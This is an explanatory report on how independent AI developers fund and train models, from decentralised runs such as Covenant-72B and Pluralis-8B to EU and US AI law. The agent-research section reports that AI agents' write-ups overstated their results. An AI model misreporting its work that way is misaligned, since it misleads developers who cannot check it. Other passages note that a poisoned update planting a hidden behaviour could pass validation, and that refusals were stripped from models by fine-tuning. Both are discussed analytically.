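| Processor leaves Civitai, 2025 | Processor's own decision | Sexual content | None mentioned | Other payment methods and a second site |
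| Civitai bans models of real people, 2025 | Payment firms and new laws | Non-consensual images and legal risk | None mentioned | Fewer public hosts for such models |
| Stripe suspends Kickstarter campaigns, 2025–26 | Stripe's own review | Adult content | Kickstarter lobbied Stripe | Some reversals, some creators left |

Outside attention prompted several of these decisions. Patreon, a site for regular payments to creators, removed three accounts selling non-consensual AI pornography after a reporter asked about them, according to 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon*. Relying on outside attention is a poor way to find dangerous capability research, because such research may be obscure and too technical to make anyone angry, while a harmless project with an alarming name is more likely to attract a petition.

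Most of the projects moved or carried on in another form, but news coverage makes this look easier than it is, because a project that gives up after a refusal is less likely to be reported than one that opens its own website. Pornography also has an unusually large market, so new hosts and payment firms have a reason to serve it. A niche biology project might struggle to find a second platform and have to stop, unless its founder could pay for it alone.

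Timing also mattered. Kickstarter could withhold all of Unstable Diffusion's money because it acted before the campaign's deadline. Once it had paid the Glowing Plant team, a new rule could only affect later projects.

### The objection to private power

Platforms have understandable reasons for using simple and sometimes vague rules. Kickstarter's staff can check whether a page discloses AI much more easily than predict how an engineered plant will behave outdoors. Google says explaining how it detects abuse would help people evade the system. Kickstarter argued in its apology that one set of rules would at least have kept Stripe from surprising creators halfway through a campaign.

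Critics object that these companies decide what people can fund or publish without being accountable to those people. Pat Shand, a comics writer who built a business on Kickstarter, accepted age checks and reasonable covering of nudity but didn't want creators censored "at the whim" of a payment processor. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* acknowledges that people were using some AI models on Civitai to cause harm, but criticises payment firms for extending the same pressure to games. In 2013, Popular Science asked whether Kickstarter would next find stem cells or vaccines too controversial.

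The objection is strongest when a few companies control a service that everyone needs. A researcher can try Indiegogo if Kickstarter turns them away, but has far fewer options if the major card processors refuse them. The same concentration makes payment firms unusually effective at stopping harmful work, so it's hard to get this benefit without giving them a lot of power over legitimate work.

In its *Original Complaint* (2024), Coast Runner alleges that Kickstarter and Indiegogo illegally conspired to deny it crowdfunding in order to appease political pressure from an unnamed person and organisation. The suit relies on federal and Texas antitrust law. Even if Coast Runner won, the ruling would probably do little to help a researcher whom a single platform had refused on its own initiative, because there would be no conspiracy to allege.

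## How do independent developers pay for and train AI models?

Computing power is usually an independent AI developer's biggest expense. Few individuals can afford much of it, so independent projects have had to find donors, investors or large numbers of contributors. A developer can't produce a model without computing power, whereas a payment firm or model host can only make a project harder to fund or publish.

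### Donors, investors and tokens

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. They wanted to make an open equivalent of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, but couldn't afford the computing power. Google gave them free time on its AI chips through a programme for researchers. The cloud company CoreWeave later provided the chips (GPUs) to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which the group released in 2022. No university had to approve the work, but a refusal from either company would have set it back badly. EleutherAI became a non-profit with paid researchers in 2023.

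Fine-tuning costs much less than training a model from scratch, so small donors can support it. Some hobbyists collect monthly donations on sites such as Patreon and spend them on rented GPUs. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave grants, without taking an ownership stake, to several people who were improving open-weight models in public. One of them was Eric Hartford, who made "uncensored" models by removing examples of refusals from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that well-informed funders don't always want more safeguards.

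The start-ups Nous Research, Prime Intellect and Pluralis Research work on a larger scale, training models on computers linked over the internet. Venture capital firms have invested in all three. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that outside contributors who wanted to help train INTELLECT-1, an early Prime Intellect model, had to rent GPUs that the company had selected, at about $20 an hour.

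Other projects pay their contributors in tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that strangers trained together over the internet. The company behind it, Covenant AI, ran the project on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power to AI tasks. As in a token sale, some contributors may care only about the token's price, so rewards can attract a lot of computing power from people with no interest in what the model does.

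Blockchains can also automate some of the organiser's job. Nous Research explains in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that programs on the Solana blockchain coordinate its training runs "with no human intermediary". The programs only manage the computers, though, and Nous Research still chooses which models to train and what data to use.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A hobbyist can fine-tune even a fairly large model at home. Willison (2024), a programmer's blog post, describes a tool for fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a desktop computer with two gaming GPUs. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 GB. A method called QLoRA stores each parameter in about 4 bits, reducing the total to 35 GB, and then trains a small set of added parameters. The tool splits the 35 GB between the two GPUs, which hold 24 GB each.

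Fine-tuning a model is much cheaper than training a base model because it takes far less computing. Covenant AI trained its base model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned it into a chatbot using 14.8 billion. Each token requires roughly the same amount of computing in both stages, so the fine-tuning needed only about 1.3% as much as the original training.

Even companies that can train new models often start with someone else's. Nous Research trained Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, from scratch. When Lidin and colleagues tested a version from its first run on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 24.2%, while guessing would score about 25%. Nous Research then announced that it was moving "from provability to performance" and planned to fine-tune a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that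 created TikTok.

Some kinds of fine-tuning also work well on scattered computers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes its more successful approaches more likely. Most of the work is generating these attempts, which separate computers can do without much communication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that Prime Intellect used over 800 machines in this way to fine-tune INTELLECT-2. But the company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, which suggests that developers still have reason to avoid pooling strangers' computers when they can get enough GPUs in one place.

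### Hiring AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. An independent developer can now use an agent for much of the programming that once required a team. Anyone with a credit card can pay an AI company to use one, which makes the company another point where the work could be checked.

AI agents are already useful for improving an existing training recipe. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training code for a small language model. The agent made about 700 changes and found about 20 improvements, according to *Autoresearch* (2026), a summary of a newsletter on the experiment. Together, these improvements cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

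AI agents are also getting better at fine-tuning. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) describes PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can fine-tune other models by themselves. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% roughly six months later. Clark expects that within two years an agent will be able to take an objective, find a suitable open-weight model and improve it for that purpose. If so, developers will need money and a goal to fine-tune a model, but hardly any expertise.

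Agents have had more trouble coming up with new ideas. In August 2026 Prime Intellect tested them on the nanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a set standard as efficiently as possible. People had cut training from 3,290 steps to 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 performed much better than the other agents, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

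People have found new methods in the same competition. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on how AI research progresses, gives the example of Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Muon came out of work on the speedrun in October 2024 and cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Researchers have since built it into a method for training models over the internet. A discovery on a small model can therefore matter to much larger projects, though many tricks that work on small models probably don't transfer as well.

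Owen and Bye (2026), in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested inventiveness more directly. They asked agents to find a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. That method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's improvement and Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method.

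The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. This is a particular problem for independent developers who work alone, since they have no colleague to notice. They could easily publish a method that doesn't work, or believe that a safety measure has succeeded when it hasn't.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Among other problems, the agents misjudged what makes research publishable and had trouble backing out of dead ends.

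One training method and two papers are a small sample, and results like these may soon be out of date. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train a small image-recognition model. In that contest, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the length of training, while the newer Fable introduced new ideas. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were also becoming harder to measure on such tasks.

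Developers who use AI agents still have to pay for experiments. OpenRSI, a project that tests whether agents can improve the development of large models, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a single run would cost roughly $12,000 to $42,000, and the project is asking for sponsors. Few individuals could pay for experiments on this scale, although many could pay for the agent itself.

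### How Covenant-72B's contributors trained one model

Training a large new model from scratch costs even more. In decentralised training, many parties share the cost by training one model together on their own computers, linked over the internet.

The main difficulty is communication between GPUs. In a data centre, groups of GPUs each train a copy of the model on different text, then combine their changes over very fast cables after every step. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years to train this way at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

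Covenant-72B's participants, known as peers, communicated less often and sent much less each time. A round of training went like this:

1. Every peer starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it for 30 steps on its own share of the text, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. The peer subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The differences are its update, with one value for each of the 72 billion parameters.
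3. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 largest in each block (positive or negative) and rounds those to 2 bits each.
4. It stores whatever it left out, so that it can add most of this to its next update.
5. It uploads the compressed update. A program called a validator selects up to 20 updates, and every peer downloads them, averages them and applies the average to the model from step 1. All the peers now have the same model again.

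Step 4 is called error feedback. If Δ is the new update and e is the stored remainder, the peer compresses 0.95e + Δ and sends the result, s. The new remainder is 0.95e + Δ − s. Suppose one parameter changes by 1 unit every round, which is too little to get into the top 64. Its stored value grows from 1 to 1.95 and then 2.85, and would approach 20 if it were never sent. At some point it will probably be large enough to send, so small but consistent changes are delayed rather than lost.

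At 32 bits per value, a full update would be 288 GB and take nearly six hours to upload at 110 megabits per second. Keeping 64 values from each block of 4,096 leaves 1.125 billion. Each needs 2 bits for its size and sign, plus 12 bits to record which of the block's 4,096 positions it occupies. At 14 bits each, the values take up about 2 GB, which is 146 times smaller than the full update.

Downloading takes longer because each peer needs everyone else's updates. With 20 contributors, that's nearly 40 GB per round. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds on average, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second for each node. A single connection at that speed would need over ten minutes to download 40 GB. The figures fit best if the limit applied separately to each of a peer's GPUs, so the peers probably had connections of several gigabits per second, much faster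 than most homes have.

The GPUs spent about 94% of their time training. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, the figure was 82%, even though its contributors communicated only once every 100 steps.

### How the validator scores strangers

Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the project needed a way to reject bad work. The validator scored a peer's update by how much it improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. To save time, the validator tested only some of the peers in each round and kept a running ranking, similar to a chess rating. It also ran quicker checks on every peer, such as whether the peer was using the current version of the model.

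Peers could try to earn rewards by copying one another. To catch this, the validator assigned different text to different peers and tested each update on the peer's own text and on other text. If an update improved the model more on the other text, the peer received a negative score, since it probably hadn't trained on its own share. The system also rescaled each update so that one unusually large contribution couldn't dominate the average. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

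This is a sensible way to pay for useful work, but a weak safeguard against misuse. An update that improved the model's predictions while planting a hidden behaviour might well pass. The scoring also doesn't measure whether the finished model is dangerous, so an honest group of peers could train a harmful model and all receive good scores.

### The results beside Llama 2

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with models that companies and research groups had trained in data centres, including Meta's Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B is almost the same size as Covenant-72B, but Meta trained it on nearly twice as many tokens.

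| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9% | 80.4% |

After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored 26.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 10.7% for Llama 2's chat version, but it did worse than that model on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

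These results show that strangers can train a large, working model over the internet, but not that such a model can compete with current ones. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years before the Covenant-72B paper came out in March 2026. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also can't isolate the effect of decentralised training, because the models learned from different data. Covenant AI had access to better public datasets than existed in 2023, and these may have hidden some loss of quality from the compression.

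### Permissionless, but not for hobbyists

Covenant-72B was permissionless, meaning anyone could join without an organiser's approval, but each peer needed at least eight B200s, data-centre GPUs that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Twenty contributors would have had at least 160 GPUs between them.

The accepted work cost roughly $1 million, based on the paper's figures and an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per B200 GPU. A peer with eight GPUs processed about 11.8 million tokens in each 20-minute round. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 250,000 GPU-hours. The estimate excludes work the validator rejected.

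The project also relied on several companies. Covenant AI led the work and fine-tuned the finished model separately. Peers exchanged updates through a storage service run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts, though the peers might have been able to move to another service. Hugging Face hosts the model.

Pluralis-8B came closer to using hobbyists' equipment. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 contributor nodes helped to train it over 40 days from 14 May 2026. Of these nodes, 55% used consumer gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), and the rest used more expensive workstation or data-centre cards. Each node needed a GPU with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. A serious enthusiast could meet these requirements, although most home computers have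 less than 80 GB of RAM.

Smaller GPUs could take part because none of them had to hold the whole model. Pluralis divided it into seven stages. A computer in the first stage processed some text and passed its results to the next stage, and so on to the last. Corrections then travelled back along the same route. A single passage of text would normally produce about 671 megabits of data at each handover, which takes over three seconds to send on a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis designed the model so that computers could send about a hundredth as much. Computers in the same stage also averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, which stopped their copies from drifting too far apart.

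The system produced 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. The model learned slightly less well than one that Pluralis trained on a dedicated cluster for comparison. The run kept going when contributors left, including a large group who disconnected at the same time, so persuading a few volunteers to quit would not be enough to stop such a run.

A central service decided who could join the run, although Avraham and colleagues call it permissionless. The service tested applicants' hardware, confirmed that they were running unmodified software and could exclude anyone by refusing to renew their credentials. It allowed only 60 contributors at a time. In total, 612 clients (counted by internet address) tried to join, and 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full. The demand is a good sign for future projects, although the number of requests doesn't show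 how many people wanted to help and how many hoped for a reward.

Pluralis ran every computer in the first and last stages, which together had about 30% of the computing power. It also ran some of the computers in each of the other five stages. Avraham and colleagues accept that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Their longer-term goal is a network with no central organiser, in which nobody can extract the complete model and the contributors keep its value. Pluralis must have had access to every part of this model, since its own computers covered all seven stages.

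CrowdGPT is closer to a hobby project. By December 2026 it had released the design of a model with about 657 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Pluralis-8B. According to the model's description page, *Crowd-v1*, the parameters are still random numbers, and volunteers will train them together. Models are often trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Crowd-v1 would need about 13 billion tokens, which one good gaming GPU could probably process in a couple of weeks. The project is therefore mainly a test of whether volunteers can train a model together, since a model this small doesn't require it.

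Another approach tries to reduce the need for communication between computers. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) give each block of a model its own training objective, so that a computer can improve one block without waiting for the others. Their best small text model came close to one that they trained in the normal way. They also tested running a 75.8-billion-parameter model across several computers, but they did not train a model of that size.

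### How large are these runs?

A common estimate of training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Some AI laws apply only above a threshold of training compute.

For Covenant-72B, the estimate is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. For Pluralis-8B, it is 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion, or about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Avraham and colleagues measured a higher figure, 3.08 × 10²², perhaps because the formula leaves out some of the computation. The table gives the formula's estimates for the main decentralised runs and Llama 2.

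| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Up to 60 at a time, mostly with consumer GPUs |
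| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Meta only |

Covenant-72B used about 18 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B. Runs that are open to cheaper hardware currently train much smaller models, although Pluralis deliberately excluded nearly all data-centre GPUs and could have trained a larger model with them.

### Will decentralised training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. Epoch AI calculates that it would close after about five and a half years, in 2031.

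Training models at the leading scale over the internet is not forecast to happen soon, mainly for non-technical reasons. Epoch AI thinks it could be done by combining known compression methods, with some loss of quality. In one set of experiments, spreading training across eight nodes instead of one had the same effect as using a third less compute. Extending that pattern to 10,000 nodes suggests they would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result. This is a long extrapolation, but even a sixfold penalty would be much smaller than the existing gap in compute.

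The harder problem is getting enough computers. Epoch AI uses two large networks as guides. Folding@home, the volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network of that size could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the original GPT-4's. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could build an AI data centre capable of a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a leading model in 2025.

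These examples suggest that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough to sustain the current growth for three to six years. The upper figure looks optimistic, because Bitcoin attracted its equipment by paying the owners in a currency that became extremely valuable, and a training network would need to offer something comparable. Large AI companies are unlikely to help, because they can afford data centres that train models more efficiently.

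Evidence from 2026 supports the more cautious view. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when the forecast came out, falls within that range, and Pluralis-8B falls below it. Another year of 20-fold growth from the top of the range would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 25 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. Unless someone has trained a much larger model unnoticed, growth in 2026 was far slower than the earlier trend.

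## Which AI laws reach an independent developer?

The main AI laws depend on how much computing power went into a model, how much money the developer makes or what the finished product does, whereas US biosafety rules mostly depend on who pays for the work. A developer can't avoid the AI laws by crowdfunding, but most independent projects are far too small for the strictest duties to apply.

### When the EU counts a model as general-purpose

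The EU's AI Act covers much smaller models than the American laws on advanced AI do. It sets rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The Act gives no firm test for which models qualify, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

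The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The Commission chose compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate, though the Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model could qualify below 10²³. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation because the smaller models among its examples had come from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

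Much heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

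That power could become important for independent developers, because a model's compute doesn't always reflect its capability. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model's developer doesn't have to count the compute that went into the larger one, so a distilled model can be much more capable than its official compute total suggests.

### Who is responsible for a shared model

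The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", who can be a single person. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. In the Commission's view, uploading a model to a public hub for download in the EU puts it on the market, and the provider is the developer who uploads it, not the hub.

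When a consortium has several people or organisations build a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it might be the consortium itself. The Commission would decide case by case. This approach works reasonably well for the largest decentralised runs so far, because a company organised each of them, but it's much less helpful for a run without an organiser.

A hobbyist might also argue that the Act doesn't apply, because a model counts as on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". A start-up that gives away a model to attract customers probably meets this test. Someone who trains a model for fun and posts it online may not, and a person who lives off monthly donations is harder to classify. The guidelines don't settle such cases and refer readers to the EU's general guidance on product rules.

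The Act separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A model that anyone can download for any purpose is unlikely to qualify.

### Changing someone else's model

Most independent developers start with an existing model, and the European Commission didn't want every one of them to become a provider. It therefore treats them as providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it considers a change significant if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

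If the developer can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A third of 10²⁵ is about seven times the compute used to train Covenant-72B from scratch, so hardly any independent developer could reach it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

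Developers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and the data they added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, they also take on the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third rule sensibly spares hobbyists paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger. Removing a model's refusals, as Eric Hartford did, takes only a small amount of fine-tuning and could change the risk considerably. The European Commission could try to rely on the broader test of "significant change" in such a case. But its own answers to common questions describe the one-third rule as the specific test, so a developer well below the threshold would have good reason to feel legally safe.

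### Free models, donations and tokens

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions, but one that permits only non-commercial or research use doesn't qualify. A cautious developer who limits a model to researchers could therefore have more paperwork than one who releases it to everyone.

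The provider also can't make money from access to the model. The Commission counts several less obvious arrangements as making money:

- charging businesses while letting academics use the model for free
- requiring users to buy support
- offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows advertisements
- collecting users' personal data as a condition of access, except strictly for security

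Optional paid services are fine as long as the free model remains usable without them.

The guidelines don't mention donations. The test is whether the provider requires payment for the model, so a voluntary donation probably wouldn't affect the exemption. Crowdfunding the training probably wouldn't either, if the developer then released the model to everyone. A model available only to paying patrons or a campaign's backers would probably lose the exemption.

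The same reasoning suggests that paying tokens to people who contribute computing power is acceptable, because the money doesn't come from charging users. But Pluralis's long-term plan is a model that nobody can extract, which couldn't use the exemption because its parameters wouldn't be public.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's AI Office has had full powers of investigation and enforcement since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

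The European Commission can now demand information, test models, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a hobbyist with no turnover could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission would presumably impose far less. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

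The Omnibus also clarifies the AI Office's powers to inspect premises, in person or remotely, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Inspections are most useful against a company with physical premises, and the AI Office would first have to identify the provider.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and at Covenant-72B's cost per operation, it would cost roughly $200 million.

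According to the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. A non-profit with less revenue that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have to publish the basic information and report incidents, but wouldn't have to assess whether the model was dangerous.

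A hobbyist who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model is probably not a frontier developer under the law. The computing power counted for a frontier model includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, but the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold.

California's legislators knowingly left out smaller developers to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged in the law that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

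New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two tests, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will require frontier developers to make disclosures and report incidents, and will place the greatest duties on large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An earlier version identified large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version uses revenue instead and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's financial regulator will write detailed rules and help enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A donor-funded project with a large budget wouldn't count as a large developer unless its revenue also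 passed $500 million.

A less famous California rule is more likely to affect an independent developer. Since January 2026, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the state's residents has had to post documentation about its training data. The summary on CalMatters's legislation site mentions no minimum compute or revenue. According to the summary, the rule also covers substantial modifications of existing systems, which could well include fine-tuning. It doesn't require anyone to check what a model can do.

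### Washington

Federal policy has concentrated on the largest companies. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in October 2026 that the result was a licensing system in practice. It pointed out that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so its scope is unclear. A model like Covenant-72B, which is roughly as capable as one from 2023, is unlikely to be covered.

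Members of Congress have proposed several broader laws. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan draft released on 4 June 2026, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that a draft circulating that month focused on developers of powerful frontier models and left out most companies that only use AI. A House bill from July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

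A Senate draft from September could reach further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI firms, meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Whether that duty covered a one-person project would depend on how the final bill defined an AI firm.

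None of these proposals is law yet, and some could leave independent developers with fewer duties than they have now. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. The June draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override covered California's rule on training data, small developers would no longer have one of their few AI-specific duties, and a federal law aimed at frontier companies wouldn't replace it.

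### Three models under these laws

The table applies the rules to two decentralised models and an imaginary third case. Covenant AI fine-tuned Covenant-72B itself, and the Commission would treat that fine-tuning as part of the same model's development. In the imaginary case, an unconnected person does the same fine-tuning and publishes the result.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU duties for general-purpose models | California and New York frontier laws | Whom to contact |
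|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Copyright policy and training-data summary | None | Covenant AI |
| Pluralis-8B | About 3 × 10²² | Probably none | None | Pluralis Research |
| Outsider's fine-tuned version of Covenant-72B | 6.4 × 10²¹ for the fine-tuning | None | None | Whoever uploaded it |

California's rule on training data could apply to all three if Californians can use them.

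Covenant-72B used nearly five times the compute that suggests a general-purpose model, but about a twentieth of the amount that suggests systemic risk. Covenant AI led the project, so it is the obvious provider. It released the model under the Apache licence, which allows anyone to use, change and share it, so the open-source exemption should apply if the company doesn't charge for access.

The two remaining duties aren't very demanding. Lidin and colleagues have already described much of the training data, which includes about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, followed by 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material such as code and mathematics. The company would still have to enter this information in the Commission's template and adopt a copyright policy. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

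If nobody had coordinated the run, a regulator would have to identify those responsible from the records they left. Whoever first uploaded the finished model would be the most plausible provider, although they might have used a false name. Hugging Face could remove the model and might know who owned the account. Each contributor had to store updates in their own Cloudflare account, so Cloudflare probably has billing details for some of them. The regulator could also look for whoever ran the validator on Bittensor, or write to the paper's named authors, two of whom work at Mila, a research institute.

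People who only lent GPUs would be easier to find than to hold responsible, because the Commission's main powers are over providers and they probably aren't providers. The open-source exemption also makes them harder to find, because it removes the duty to appoint an EU representative, who would otherwise be the obvious person to contact.

Pluralis-8B used about 0.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the Commission's threshold of 10²³, so the Commission's rule of thumb suggests it isn't general-purpose. That isn't certain, because the guidelines aren't binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Act's introductory text says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as significantly general. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters but falls below the Commission's threshold because it trained on only 500 billion tokens. A model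 with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

A regulator could easily contact the company, which launched the run under its own name and operated some of the computers itself. Avraham and colleagues wrote the paper on behalf of a named project with an organiser, so the regulator wouldn't need to trace the 330 contributor nodes. A future version with no central organiser would be much harder to regulate. If nobody held the complete model, nobody could upload it, and a regulator would have to decide whether the people offering access to the network were jointly the model's provider.

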